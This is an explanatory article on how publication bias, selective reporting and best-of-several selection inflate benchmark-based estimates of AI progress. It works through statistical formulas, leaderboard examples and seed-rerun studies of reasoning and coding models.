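# Publication bias and selective reporting in benchmark-based estimates of AI progress

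## How benchmark scores become estimates of AI progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be competition mathematics problems, biology exam questions or bugs to fix in real software, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. Most estimates of how fast AI is improving begin with these scores. An analyst collects published scores, sorts them by date and fits a line to the highest ones.

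Published scores are not a representative sample of all scores, though, because developers run many tests before a release and decide which results to publish partly by how they came out. Researchers in medicine and psychology have long dealt with this problem, which they call publication bias and selective reporting. In AI, it may lead charts to overstate how capable models are, how quickly they are improving, or both, though it can also lead to underestimates of either.

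### From a test to a trend line

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about a hundred critical studies, traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where a groove cut into a surface gave surveyors a fixed point for measuring heights. An AI benchmark consists mainly of a test set, which is a collection of questions with known answers, and a metric, which turns a model's answers into a score. Developers should keep the test set out of their training data. The models with the best scores are called "state of the art". Bernard Koch, who studies dataset use in machine learning, told the website AIhub that a community agrees on a problem, picks a dataset to represent it and judges progress mainly by the best score.

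A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their score on a benchmark. SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can fix reported faults in real software projects, has a well-known one. As *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) explains, individuals and teams submit the entries, each consisting of a name, a date, the percentage of faults fixed and a link.

To get from a ranking to a trend, analysts usually take the running maximum, the best score reported up to each date. Here is an invented case:

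| Month | Reported score (%) | Running maximum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 46 | 46 |
| 6 | 43 | 46 |
| 9 | 55 | 55 |
| 12 | 52 | 55 |

The scores of the models from months 6 and 12 do not appear in the right-hand column. The analyst then fits a line, commonly by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. The slope of the line is the estimate of progress. Even these five scores allow three estimates. The line rises by about 13 points a year when fitted to all five scores, about 16 when fitted to the running maximum, and about 20 when fitted to only the three record-setting scores. None of the three is a mistake, but the first describes the typical new model and the other two describe the best, and readers often confuse the two kinds of estimate.

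Percentage scores cannot exceed 100, so some analysts convert a score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), before fitting a trend. A rise from 80% to 90% is then twice as large as a rise from 50% to 60%, which matches the intuition that the last questions are the hardest. However, a small error in a score near 100% can also shift the fitted line considerably.

### The path of one score

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its benchmark score can vary with the seed, the number that fixes those random choices. Three runs on the same coding questions might give 61%, 62% and 66%, an average of 63%. A developer who publishes only the 66% is reporting a real result, but it reflects luck as well as ability, and readers can seldom separate the two. Eriksson and colleagues cite an assessment of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, which found that at most ten came with repeated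 evaluations or significance tests and only four with scripts for replicating the results.

The company also scores several versions of a model privately and releases one. The versions it never discloses are called hidden variants. University researchers do something similar when they try various ideas on a benchmark and write up the most promising, as Bell and Kampman (2021) point out in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*. Much of this is good engineering, since the best-scoring version often really is the best. Its score overstates its lead only by the part that came from luck on the benchmark's particular questions. This effect is known as the winner's curse, and its size depends on how many versions competed and how noisy their scores were.

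Scores also depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, settings and computing time that a tester uses to get a model's best performance. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can find and repair flaws in proposed software designs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.24 out of 1 at medium effort and 0.45 at maximum effort. Both scores are accurate, but a trend that used ordinary settings for last year's models and maximum settings for this year's would count the effect of extra computing time as an improvement in the models. xAI's Grok 4.6 fell from 0.25 at medium effort to 0.22 at high, so more effort does not always help. A developer who wants the best score has to try several settings, and picking the highest of several results again lets luck raise the score.

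Different testers also report different scores for the same model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, compares published scores. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Red Hat AI reports 92.92 for Qwen3.5-122B, Nvidia 90.36 and Li Auto 89.48. On the Multi-challenge benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B scores 58.29 in Nvidia's report and 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. This 13-point gap is probably due more to different test set-ups than to chance. The rule in *Rufus-Air* is to prefer the owner's figure. A running maximum that drew on both sources would use 58.29.

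Next the company chooses which benchmarks to include in its announcement. In coding, these choices vary widely. *SLR-Eval* includes a survey of 39 model releases by six large developers between October 2025 and October 2026, which together reported 26 public coding benchmarks. Only Terminal-Bench appeared in nearly all the releases (34), followed by SWE-bench Pro (20). Fourteen of the 26 benchmarks were reported by only one developer, and eight of those appeared in only one release. Developers can therefore report the benchmarks on which a model does well and omit the others, a concern that *GardenBench* (2026) raises about model launches in general.

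However, a missing score is only weak evidence of a bad result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The strongest models already score above 90% on MMLU, so buyers would learn little from another such score. Developers may also skip a test because of its cost or their market position, and outsiders cannot tell these motives apart.

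Developers also decide whether to publish scores for frontier models at all. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) finds that they report most of these scores themselves, in technical reports, blog posts and model cards (the documents that describe a model at release). Independent checks follow weeks to months later, so a chart updated on launch day relies on the developer's figures.

After publication, a score still has to reach a leaderboard or database. Some of these rely on submissions, while others collect results from papers automatically. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), which covers AI that works on networks of linked items, warns that its software may merge results from incompatible test procedures. It also found that papers often compare a new method with weaker results for older methods than the best on record, a kind of selection that is not visible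 in a single paper. In 57.3% of the papers that used a dataset named Cornell, the best known result of a simple, older type of neural network beat every more elaborate method in the paper. Such comparisons make a paper's claimed improvement look bigger than it was, though they need not raise the running maximum.

Last, the analyst decides which models to include in the trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The paper excludes systems that their makers tuned heavily for one benchmark, which is a sensible way to guard against freak scores. However, a little over half of the paper's models count as "notable" under criteria that include heavy citation, a large training budget, wide use and state-of-the-art performance. A model can therefore earn that label because it scored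 well, which is selection on the quantity that the trend measures.

### Publication bias and the file drawer

Meta-science, the study of how research works, has names for most of these steps. Publication bias is the tendency for favourable results to be published and unfavourable ones not. Selective reporting happens within a study, when researchers run several analyses, variants or benchmarks and report only the favourable ones. Medical writers also use the term outcome reporting bias, which *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a review from November 2026, defines as choosing which measured outcomes to report based on their results.

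The psychologist Robert Rosenthal introduced the classic image of publication bias, the file drawer, in his 1979 paper *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. By convention, psychologists called a result significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. In the extreme case Rosenthal described, if a hundred laboratories looked for an effect that does not exist, about five would get a significant result by chance and publish it, and the other ninety-five would put their results in a drawer. The journals would then be full of false findings even though nobody had cheated.

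Real cases are milder but still serious. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) describes a comparison of journal articles on antidepressant trials with the files of the US drug regulator, the FDA. Of the 38 trials the FDA judged positive, 37 were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 of the other 14 were published as if they were positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA judged only 51% of all the trials positive. Unpublished trials and favourable reporting contributed about equally to this gap. By the FDA's verdicts, 73% of the published trials (37 of 51) were positive, so the missing trials explain the rise from 51% to 73% and favourable reporting explains the rest. In another study that the paper cites, investigators had never submitted most of the 124 unpublished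 studies, and journal editors had rejected only 6.

Bell and Kampman argue that machine learning suffers from the same biases. The parallel is good, but it fails in ways that matter for trends. Every trial of a drug estimates the same effect, so each missing trial shifts the estimate, but a running maximum tracks only the best score, so an unpublished result from a bad model would not have changed it. Selective reporting inflates the record when a developer makes many attempts at nearly the same thing and publishes only the best, such as the luckiest of ten runs of one model. A company that withholds an excellent result makes the record too low, a case with no real counterpart in Rosenthal's account.

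Benchmark tables also contain few significance tests. Bell and Kampman recount that psychologists could catch some selective reporting because suspiciously many published results were barely significant at the 5% level. Developers compete for rank instead, and selective reporting of ranks leaves no such pattern. In medicine, McGauran and colleagues report, reviewers compared papers with the original study protocols and found that 40% to 60% had added, dropped or changed a main outcome. Developers usually file no protocol before a model launch, so reviewers have nothing to compare the announcement with. The announcement also helps sell a product, and Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmarks as part of corporate marketing.

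Drug trials recruit different patients, so their chance errors tend to cancel when researchers pool the results. AI developers all use the same test questions. Years of choosing between models by their scores on these questions fit the choices to the questions (test-set reuse), and the questions or answers may get into training data (contamination). These errors shift many models' scores in the same direction, so averaging does not remove them. However, a shared test is also much easier to repeat, because anyone with access to a released model can run the same questions again, whereas repeating a drug trial is difficult.

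*Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* reports that favourable medical results appear sooner than unfavourable ones, so the early evidence on a question tends to look too good. Because this "time lag bias" changes over time, it can change the shape of a trend line as well as raise it.

### The first trend studies and the end of Papers with Code

The first researchers to study benchmark progress on a large scale took their scores from papers through the website Papers with Code, a community project started in 2018 that linked papers to their software and results. Both authors and third parties could add scores. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, used about 2,000 of the site's entries on 25 popular benchmarks to study who sets records. They found that persistent communities spanning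 several institutions did so most often, but warned against extending the result beyond their selection of benchmarks.

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) examined 3,765 language and vision benchmarks in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. Only 1,935 of them, about half, had results from three or more dates, and the rest were of little use for measuring trends. To study the shape of progress, they used only benchmarks with at least five results spanning at least a year. This left 654 benchmarks, which produced 1,079 curves of record scores over time because some benchmarks use several metrics. Of these curves, 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 rose quickly and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a time before rising sharply.

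To compare benchmarks with different metrics, Ott and colleagues divided each new record's gain by the whole gain from the first record to the last:

r_i = (R_i − R_{i−1}) / (M − A)

Here R_i is the new record, R_{i−1} is the one before it, A is the first result, and M is the last and best. The gains on each benchmark add up to 1 by construction. The measure can therefore show when a burst of gains occurred, but not whether one field advanced faster than another. The paper itself says that its analysis concerns the practice of benchmarking more than gains in capability.

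Ott and colleagues also checked how many record results Papers with Code had missed. They read a random sample of 365 from 7,595 papers connected with 20 benchmark datasets and found 14 with record results, which implies about 291 in the whole collection. Papers with Code held 95, or roughly a third. Because this estimate rests on only 14 papers, sampling error means the true share could be anything from a fifth to a little over a half. Still, many records were missing, and a missing record can only lower the running maximum or leave it unchanged. Ott and colleagues mention an earlier finding that the site favoured recent work. If so, its curves may have started too low and risen too steeply, even if no scores were inflated.

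Papers with Code joined Facebook's AI division in 2019, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed the site in July 2025, according to *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), a page from Codesota, a would-be successor. In *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) list old result tables and links to independent code among the losses, and consider them not fully recoverable. The numbers may be more recoverable than they suggest, since the archived data remain public, according to the course provider Coursera, but there is no longer a live record to which anyone can add a score.

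The replacements select results differently. López-Moreno and colleagues report that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, took over the initiative but accepts only models publicly available on its platform, so closed commercial models cannot enter. One of its staff, who posts on Hacker News as nielz_r, has been rebuilding the old leaderboards with AI agents and had so far processed only papers already known to be state of the art. Starting with those papers is an efficient way to draw a running maximum, but it leaves out the ordinary results that a statistician would need to judge how much luck contributed to the records.

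### Level and slope

The best reported score at time t is R(t) = T(t) + B(t), where T(t) is the score the best model would get on a fresh test free of selection, and B(t) is the amount selection adds or subtracts. B(t) is the level error, the error in estimating how capable models are at time t. Its rate of change is the slope error, the error in estimating how fast they improve.

Selective reporting can make scores too high without making progress look too fast. If the true best score rises by 12 points a year and selection always adds 3 points, the chart is too high on every date and passes each milestone three months early, but its slope is correct. If the 3 points instead build up from zero over three years, the chart shows 13 points of progress a year, and a forecast based on it gets worse the further ahead it extends. If the overstatement shrinks from 6 points to zero over the same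 period, perhaps because independent testers have taken over from the developers, the chart shows only 10 points of progress a year, even though every score before the end is too high. Retesting one year's models can therefore reveal an error in the level, but detecting an error in the slope requires retesting another year's models as well.

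## How selection changes the level and the slope of a trend

The size of the level error B(t) depends on what developers select from. In the simplest case, a company scores several equally good variants of a model on one benchmark and publishes the best score. A formula gives the average overstatement in this case and helps show when selection changes the slope of a trend and when it only raises the level.

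### The best of several equal variants

A score is noisy partly because a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. A model with a true score p would get a slightly different score on each draw, and the typical size of the deviation, the standard error, is

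σ = √(p(1−p)/n)

for n questions with right-or-wrong answers. With 500 questions and a true score of 80%, σ is about 1.8 percentage points. This assumes that the questions are unrelated. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error three times as large as the simple calculation gives.

If k variants have the same true score and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the best of their k scores exceeds the true score by σ·m_k on average. Here m_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, give m_k as 1.163 for five draws and 1.539 for ten. For 100 draws it is about 2.51. If σ is about 1.8 points, reporting the best of ten variants therefore adds about 2.8 points on average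 to a true score of 80%. Readers can seldom correct for this because, as Bajgar and colleagues complain, researchers usually do not say how many runs they made.

Variants of one model are not independent, though, because they all take the same test. If the questions happen to suit one version, they probably suit its siblings too. One can write the error of variant i as

error_i = σ(√ρ·S + √(1−ρ)·U_i)

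where S is a standard normal draw that all the variants share, U_i is the variant's own draw, and ρ is the correlation between any two variants' errors. Statisticians use this split routinely for equally correlated quantities, as in *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026). Picking the best variant cannot exploit S, which raises or lowers every score by the same amount. Only the luckiest U_i helps, and S averages zero over many possible tests, so

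average overstatement = σ·√(1−ρ)·m_k

If ρ is 0.75, the factor √(1−ρ) is one half, and the ten variants add about 1.4 points instead of 2.8. For a true score of 80% on 500 questions, the overstatement in points is:

| Variants (k) | m_k | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.08 | 1.47 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.75 | 1.95 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.49 | 3.17 | 2.24 |
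| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.80 | 4.10 | 2.90 |

The first few variants account for a large share of the bias. At any of these correlations, going from one variant to ten adds nearly as much bias as going from ten to 1,000.

### How much luck models share

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models question by question. On most benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores was about the same as the variance of one model's score. If two scores are equally noisy and have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2(1−ρ) times the variance of one, so this result implies a ρ of about 0.5. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that pairs drawn from 66 older image-recognition models were right or wrong together on 85% of test images on average, compared with 62%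 if their mistakes had been independent. That implies a somewhat higher ρ, about 0.6.

Variants of a single model share only part of their luck, because their answers vary randomly. Under the distribution of question difficulty that Wang found to fit the data, two runs of the same model correlate at only 0.5 if each answers every question once. Averaging three answers per question raises the correlation to 0.75 and lowers σ from 1.8 points to about 1.5. So picking the best of ten equally good variants of a model that truly scores 80% probably adds between one and two points, depending on how many answers per question the developer averages.

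Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, tested the effect of shared questions. They ran one small language model in eight configurations, varying the randomness of its answers, the number of worked examples in the prompt and whether it reasoned before answering. They treated each configuration's accuracy on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, as its true accuracy, then drew small tests from these questions 20,000 times. When all eight configurations took the same 64 questions, the best score exceeded the best true accuracy by 3.09 points on average. When each configuration took its own eight questions, also 64 in total, the excess averaged 18.87 points.

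Part of this sixfold difference comes from the shorter tests, because the standard error is 2.8 times as large with eight questions as with 64. Most of the rest comes from shared luck. With separate questions, the formula predicts that the luckiest of the eight errors will be about 24 points, and the researchers measured 24.07. The overstatement was smaller, at 18.87 points, because the configurations were not equally good and the luckiest did not always win. With shared questions, the luckiest error averaged 5.15 points, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.64.

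The formula does worse on short tests near the ceiling. A model with a true score above 95% cannot be overstated by more than five points, but the formula, which assumes a bell curve, can predict more. For three groups of simple classifiers in this range, each with eight questions of its own, it predicted an excess of 7.6 to 7.9 points, while Viakhirev and colleagues measured 2.1 to 2.4. In their largest tests, with 1,024 questions in total, the formula was typically only about 4% too high. They also proved a limit that does not assume a bell curve. If no two variants' errors are negatively correlated and all variants are equally noisy, the average overstatement cannot exceed σ(k−1)/√k, which is 5.1 points for the ten variants above.

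A more serious gap is that the formula treats the variants as fixed before testing begins, while in practice developers use one result to design the next variant. Mania and colleagues explain that the possible error for k models fixed in advance grows in proportion to √(log k/n), but combining models according to their past scores can create a bias that grows as fast as √(k/n). Going from 10 attempts to 100 multiplies the first quantity by 1.4 and the second by 3.2. They argue that real benchmarks stay far from this worst case because the models people try are so similar. Checking this for a particular benchmark requires new test questions.

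### When selection tilts the line

An analyst who fits a line by least squares to scores R_i from dates t_i gets the slope

b = Σ(t_i − t̄)R_i / Σ(t_i − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average date. Each score enters this sum multiplied by a fixed weight, so the slope of the reported scores is the slope of the true scores plus the slope of the overstatements. The deviations t_i − t̄ add up to zero, which is why a constant overstatement drops out of the slope completely, whether it is 3 points or 30. The shared luck S has roughly this effect on a benchmark that never changes its questions. If the 500 questions happen to be a little easier than others of their kind, every model on the chart looks slightly too good for as long as people use the test, and the slope hardly changes.

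Suppose that no model improves for two years while the number of equally good entrants grows from 10 to 100. With ρ at 0.75, the average overstatement rises from 1.38 to 2.24 points, so the record climbs by about 0.9 points. With ρ at 0.5, it climbs by about 1.2. Either increase would look like an ordinary advance on a leaderboard. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench, rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points.

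Spread over two years, the 0.9-point error adds about 0.43 points a year to the measured trend. This overstates the rate of progress by 2% if true scores rise by 20 points a year, but by 43% if they rise by 1 point a year. Luck of this kind is therefore a poor explanation for a steep trend, but it can account for much of the slow improvement at the top of a crowded leaderboard.

### What the number of records reveals

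Another check on real progress counts records and ignores their size. If n entries are equally good, each is equally likely to be the best so far, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/n. Krug's *Records in a changing world* shows that the expected number of records is then about ln n + 0.58, whatever the distribution of scores. Sharing luck does not change this number, because S does not affect the ranking.

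SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries when Xu and colleagues took their snapshot in February 2026. If all 173 had been equally good, there should have been about 5.7 record scores over the leaderboard's whole history, give or take two. There were 13 in 2025 alone, so the entries must have been getting better. Developers may have made many attempts that they never submitted, but the expected number of records grows so slowly that ten attempts for every published entry would raise it only to about eight.

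Sports statisticians have run into the same difficulty. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) notes that leaderboards keep only the best performances, so nobody knows how many attempts lie behind a record. It also reports that only some track and field records have improved faster than they would have if athletes' abilities had stayed constant. Krug describes the statistician Yang's attempt to explain Olympic records by population growth, which supplies more contenders each time. Yang put that growth at about 8% every four years, which in the long run would give a new record at only about 7% of Games. Records were set much more often than that, so population growth could not explain their frequency.

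Krug also considers the case where ability improves steadily. The chance that a new entry sets a record then settles at a constant value instead of falling towards zero, because old entries, however lucky, are soon overtaken, and so the overstatement levels off too. If scores follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that often describes maxima, the record line ends up above the true trend by as much as the best of 1/P equally good entries would be, where P is the chance that a new entry sets a record. If a quarter of entries set records, for example, the record line is as inflated as the best score of four equally good models, however long the list grows. Fast progress therefore protects the slope from the accumulation of entries, but not from each developer trying more and more hidden variants before every release.

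### What makes the overstatement grow or shrink

Growth in the number of variants has a limited effect because m_k rises slowly. Going from 10 variants to 100 raises it by 0.97, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by 0.73. If developers try ten times as many variants every two years, the slope error shrinks slightly over time.

Changing the length of the test can matter more than changing the number of entrants. The overstatement is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks, as Xu and colleagues point out. The newer agentic benchmarks, in which models carry out tasks with many steps, have tended to be short. Wang notes that the leading ones often have fewer than 1,000 tasks and that Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100. With 100 tasks, a true score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, and reporting the best of ten variants with ρ at 0.75 adds about 3.1 points.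 A chart that switched from a 500-task test to an equally hard 100-task test would therefore gain 1.7 points from luck, about twice as much as from the tenfold increase in entrants.

Testers can reduce the overstatement caused by selection by having each model answer every question several times. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is spread evenly, four answers per question halve the variance of a single score, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains. Repeats reduce the overstatement more. Equally good runs of one model differ only in the randomness of their answers, so four answers per question cut the overstatement to a half and sixteen cut it to a quarter. Different models also do better on different questions, which repeats cannot average away, but Wang found that randomness in the answers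 usually contributes more to the gap between two models than the choice of questions does. If testers have been running more repeats each year, recent scores are less inflated than old ones and the trend looks too flat.

The overstatement also depends on how close the competitors are. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, observe that the bias is worst when many candidates are close to the top, and their adjustment for it shrinks as the winner's lead grows. Smith and Winkler (2007) quantify this in a published correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. When three options are equally good, the chosen one's estimated value exceeds its true value by 0.85 standard errors on average. When the true values are one standard error apart, the excess is still 0.54, and at three standard errors it falls to 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 for a spacing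 of one, so the effect fades much more slowly than they first reported. For different models on SWE-bench Verified, the relevant standard error is about 1.3 points if ρ is 0.5, excluding the luck the models share. Leaders separated by a point or so are therefore close enough for the winner's curse to matter, and if the top has become more crowded over the years, the curse has been adding to the slope.

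Developers can avoid most of the problem by choosing a variant on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. Bajgar and colleagues show that the expected gain on the reported test is then proportional to the correlation between results on the two sets. Luck specific to the first set drops out, so the remaining gain mostly reflects real differences between the variants. The bias B can also be negative, for example when a benchmark launches with questions chosen because current models fail them. Progress then looks too fast as B returns to zero.

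### Percentages and log-odds

The standard error is largest at a score of 50% and shrinks towards either end of the scale. With 500 questions, ten variants and ρ at 0.75, the overstatement is 1.7 points at a true score of 50%, 1.4 at 80% and 1.0 at 90%. If the number of variants stays the same, a benchmark on which models rise from 50% to 90% will therefore slightly understate progress. This also changes the earlier example of 20 points a year. If models go from 50% to 90% in two years while the number of variants grows from 10 to 100, the overstatement is 1.7 points at both ends and the measured slope is almost exactly right, because the smaller standard error offsets the effect of the extra variants.

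On the log-odds scale, selection makes the fitted line slightly too steep instead of too shallow. Overstating a score by 2 points adds 0.08 to the log-odds at 50% but 0.25 at 90%, and this difference outweighs the smaller noise at 90%. Selecting among the ten variants therefore adds 0.07 to the log-odds at 50% and 0.11 at 90%. The slope error is still small, about 2% of the real rise of 2.2, or about 5% if the number of variants also grows from 10 to 100. But the same selection, applied to the same models, can make progress look slower on one scale and faster on the other. A paper that reports a slope error should therefore state which scale it uses.

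### From points to dates

Forecasters often want to know when AI systems will reach some threshold. To convert a level error into a date error, one divides it by the slope:

date error = B / b

An overstatement of 1.4 points makes scores appear to reach a threshold about 25 days early if they rise by 20 points a year, and 1.4 years early if they rise by 1 point a year. The size of this error depends on the slope at the threshold. On a benchmark where the log-odds rise by 1 a year, scores rise by 25 points a year around 50% but by only 9 points a year around 90%, so the same overstatement makes scores appear to reach the threshold about three weeks early at 50% and eight weeks early at 90%.

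If there is also a slope error e, and the threshold is h years away, the total date error is roughly (B + e·h)/b as long as both errors are small. Take a model that truly scores 60%, real progress of 10 points a year and a threshold of 90%, which is three years away. An overstatement of 1.4 points and a slope error of 0.43 points a year together bring the forecast forward by about three months. Now take a model at 87% with progress of 1 point a year. The threshold is again three years away, but the same two errors make the forecast almost two years too early. (The rough formula no longer works here, and one has to compute the crossing point itself.)

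For a measure that grows exponentially, the error in level is expressed as the ratio of the reported value to the true value instead of a difference in points. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, overstating every horizon by 20% makes a forecast date less than two months too early, and overstating every horizon by a factor of two makes it seven months too early. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect the more doublings a forecast covers. Going from a horizon of one hour to one of 167 hours, a month of human work, takes 7.4 doublings, so if the true doubling time is eight months instead of seven, the month-long horizon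 arrives more than seven months later.

The paper estimated with 80% confidence that the one-month horizon would arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if the long-run trend continued, and said it could arrive as early as 2027 if the faster trend of 2024–2025 continued instead. To get the 80% range, the researchers randomly resampled their tasks, runs and models 10,000 times and recorded how far the date moved. They had tested the 11 models in the trend themselves, so the estimate does not depend on which scores developers chose to announce. In general, though, resampling cannot detect selection. Resampling a set of published scores shows how much the date would vary with other scores of the same kind, but if all the published scores are too high, every resampled set will be too high as well. The paper acknowledges that systematic biases may affect the forecast more than the noise it measured.

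## Experiments that rerun published results with new seeds and equal tuning

Rerunning experiments can show whether published scores are all too high, which resampling those scores cannot. Some researchers retest a finished model with new seeds. Others retrain the model with new seeds, which change its random starting values and the random order of its training data.

A model that got lucky in training stays better, at least if its advantage extends beyond the questions on one test. A gain from luck in a test run does not last. Luck in training therefore barely distorts a chart of the best available models, but it misleads people about methods, because they credit a new technique with a gain that the old technique might have produced with another seed.

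### Reasoning models under a common protocol

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Six had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and three had 7 billion. They ran each model 20 times, with a new seed each time, on each of three mathematics tests: AIME'24 (30 questions), AMC'23 (40) and MATH500 (500).

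One question is worth 3.3 points on AIME'24 and 2.5 on AMC'23, so scores can easily move by several points between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues report a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs, since independent answers to 30 questions cannot produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. In the paper's main results, the standard deviations are mostly between 2 and 9 points on the AIME and AMC tests and mostly under 2 on MATH500.

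Even with these smaller figures, selective reporting can raise a score considerably. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting point for many of the other models, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. By the best-of-k formula, a developer who ran it ten times and published the best run would add about 7 points to its score without changing the model.

Scores also depended on other details of the test. One model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, moved scores by up to 15 points. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another.

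Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models on the same hardware and software, using the best settings for each model. Several of these models were versions of R1-Distill-1.5B with extra reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The table shows some of the averages, over ten runs for AIME and AMC and three for MATH500, with the standard deviation between single runs:

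| Model | MATH500 | AMC'23 | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 71.5 ± 3.9 | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 85.1 ± 0.8 | 75.0 ± 3.3 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 84.2 ± 1.1 | 69.2 ± 5.5 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 86.6 ± 1.9 | 72.5 ± 5.4 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 87.9 ± 1.2 | 78.8 ± 4.1 | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
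| DeepScaleR | 87.8 ± 1.0 | 76.2 ± 4.6 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and a third test, but the rerun found no significant gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly on its starting model. They credit FastCuRL with modest gains, but these fell from 7.6 points on AIME'24 to 4.7 on AIME'25, while DeepScaleR's stayed at about 8.

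The paper also argues that the recent gains on AIME'24 all fall within the spread of R1-Distill's own runs. The spread of single runs is a fair test for a paper that reports one run, but it is too strict for the averages in the table. An average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run, and by that measure the AIME'24 gains of FastCuRL and DeepScaleR both exceed three standard errors.

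Other kinds of training still produced large gains in the same reruns. Reinforcement learning raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not already been trained to imitate a stronger reasoner, from 64.3% to 79.4%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions written by a larger one, raised another 7-billion-parameter model's AIME'24 score from 12.3% to 53.0%, a gain too large for differences between seeds to plausibly explain.

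### Repeated runs on longer tests

A test of thirty questions is unusually noisy, but scores on larger tests also vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each with two scaffolds (the software through which a model reads files and runs commands) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

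Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's answers repeatable, did not remove the variation. Small numerical differences in the computation still changed occasional words, and the attempts diverged from that point. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one combination, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the median record on this leaderboard in 2025 was a gain of 0.8 points, so a single rerun could erase or double a typical gain.

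Most of this noise comes from tasks near the limit of a model's ability. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes five identical runs of one mid-range model. Of 32 test cases, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score still had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

### Repeated training

Repeating the training takes much more compute, so there is less evidence, and the results conflict. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The versions scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

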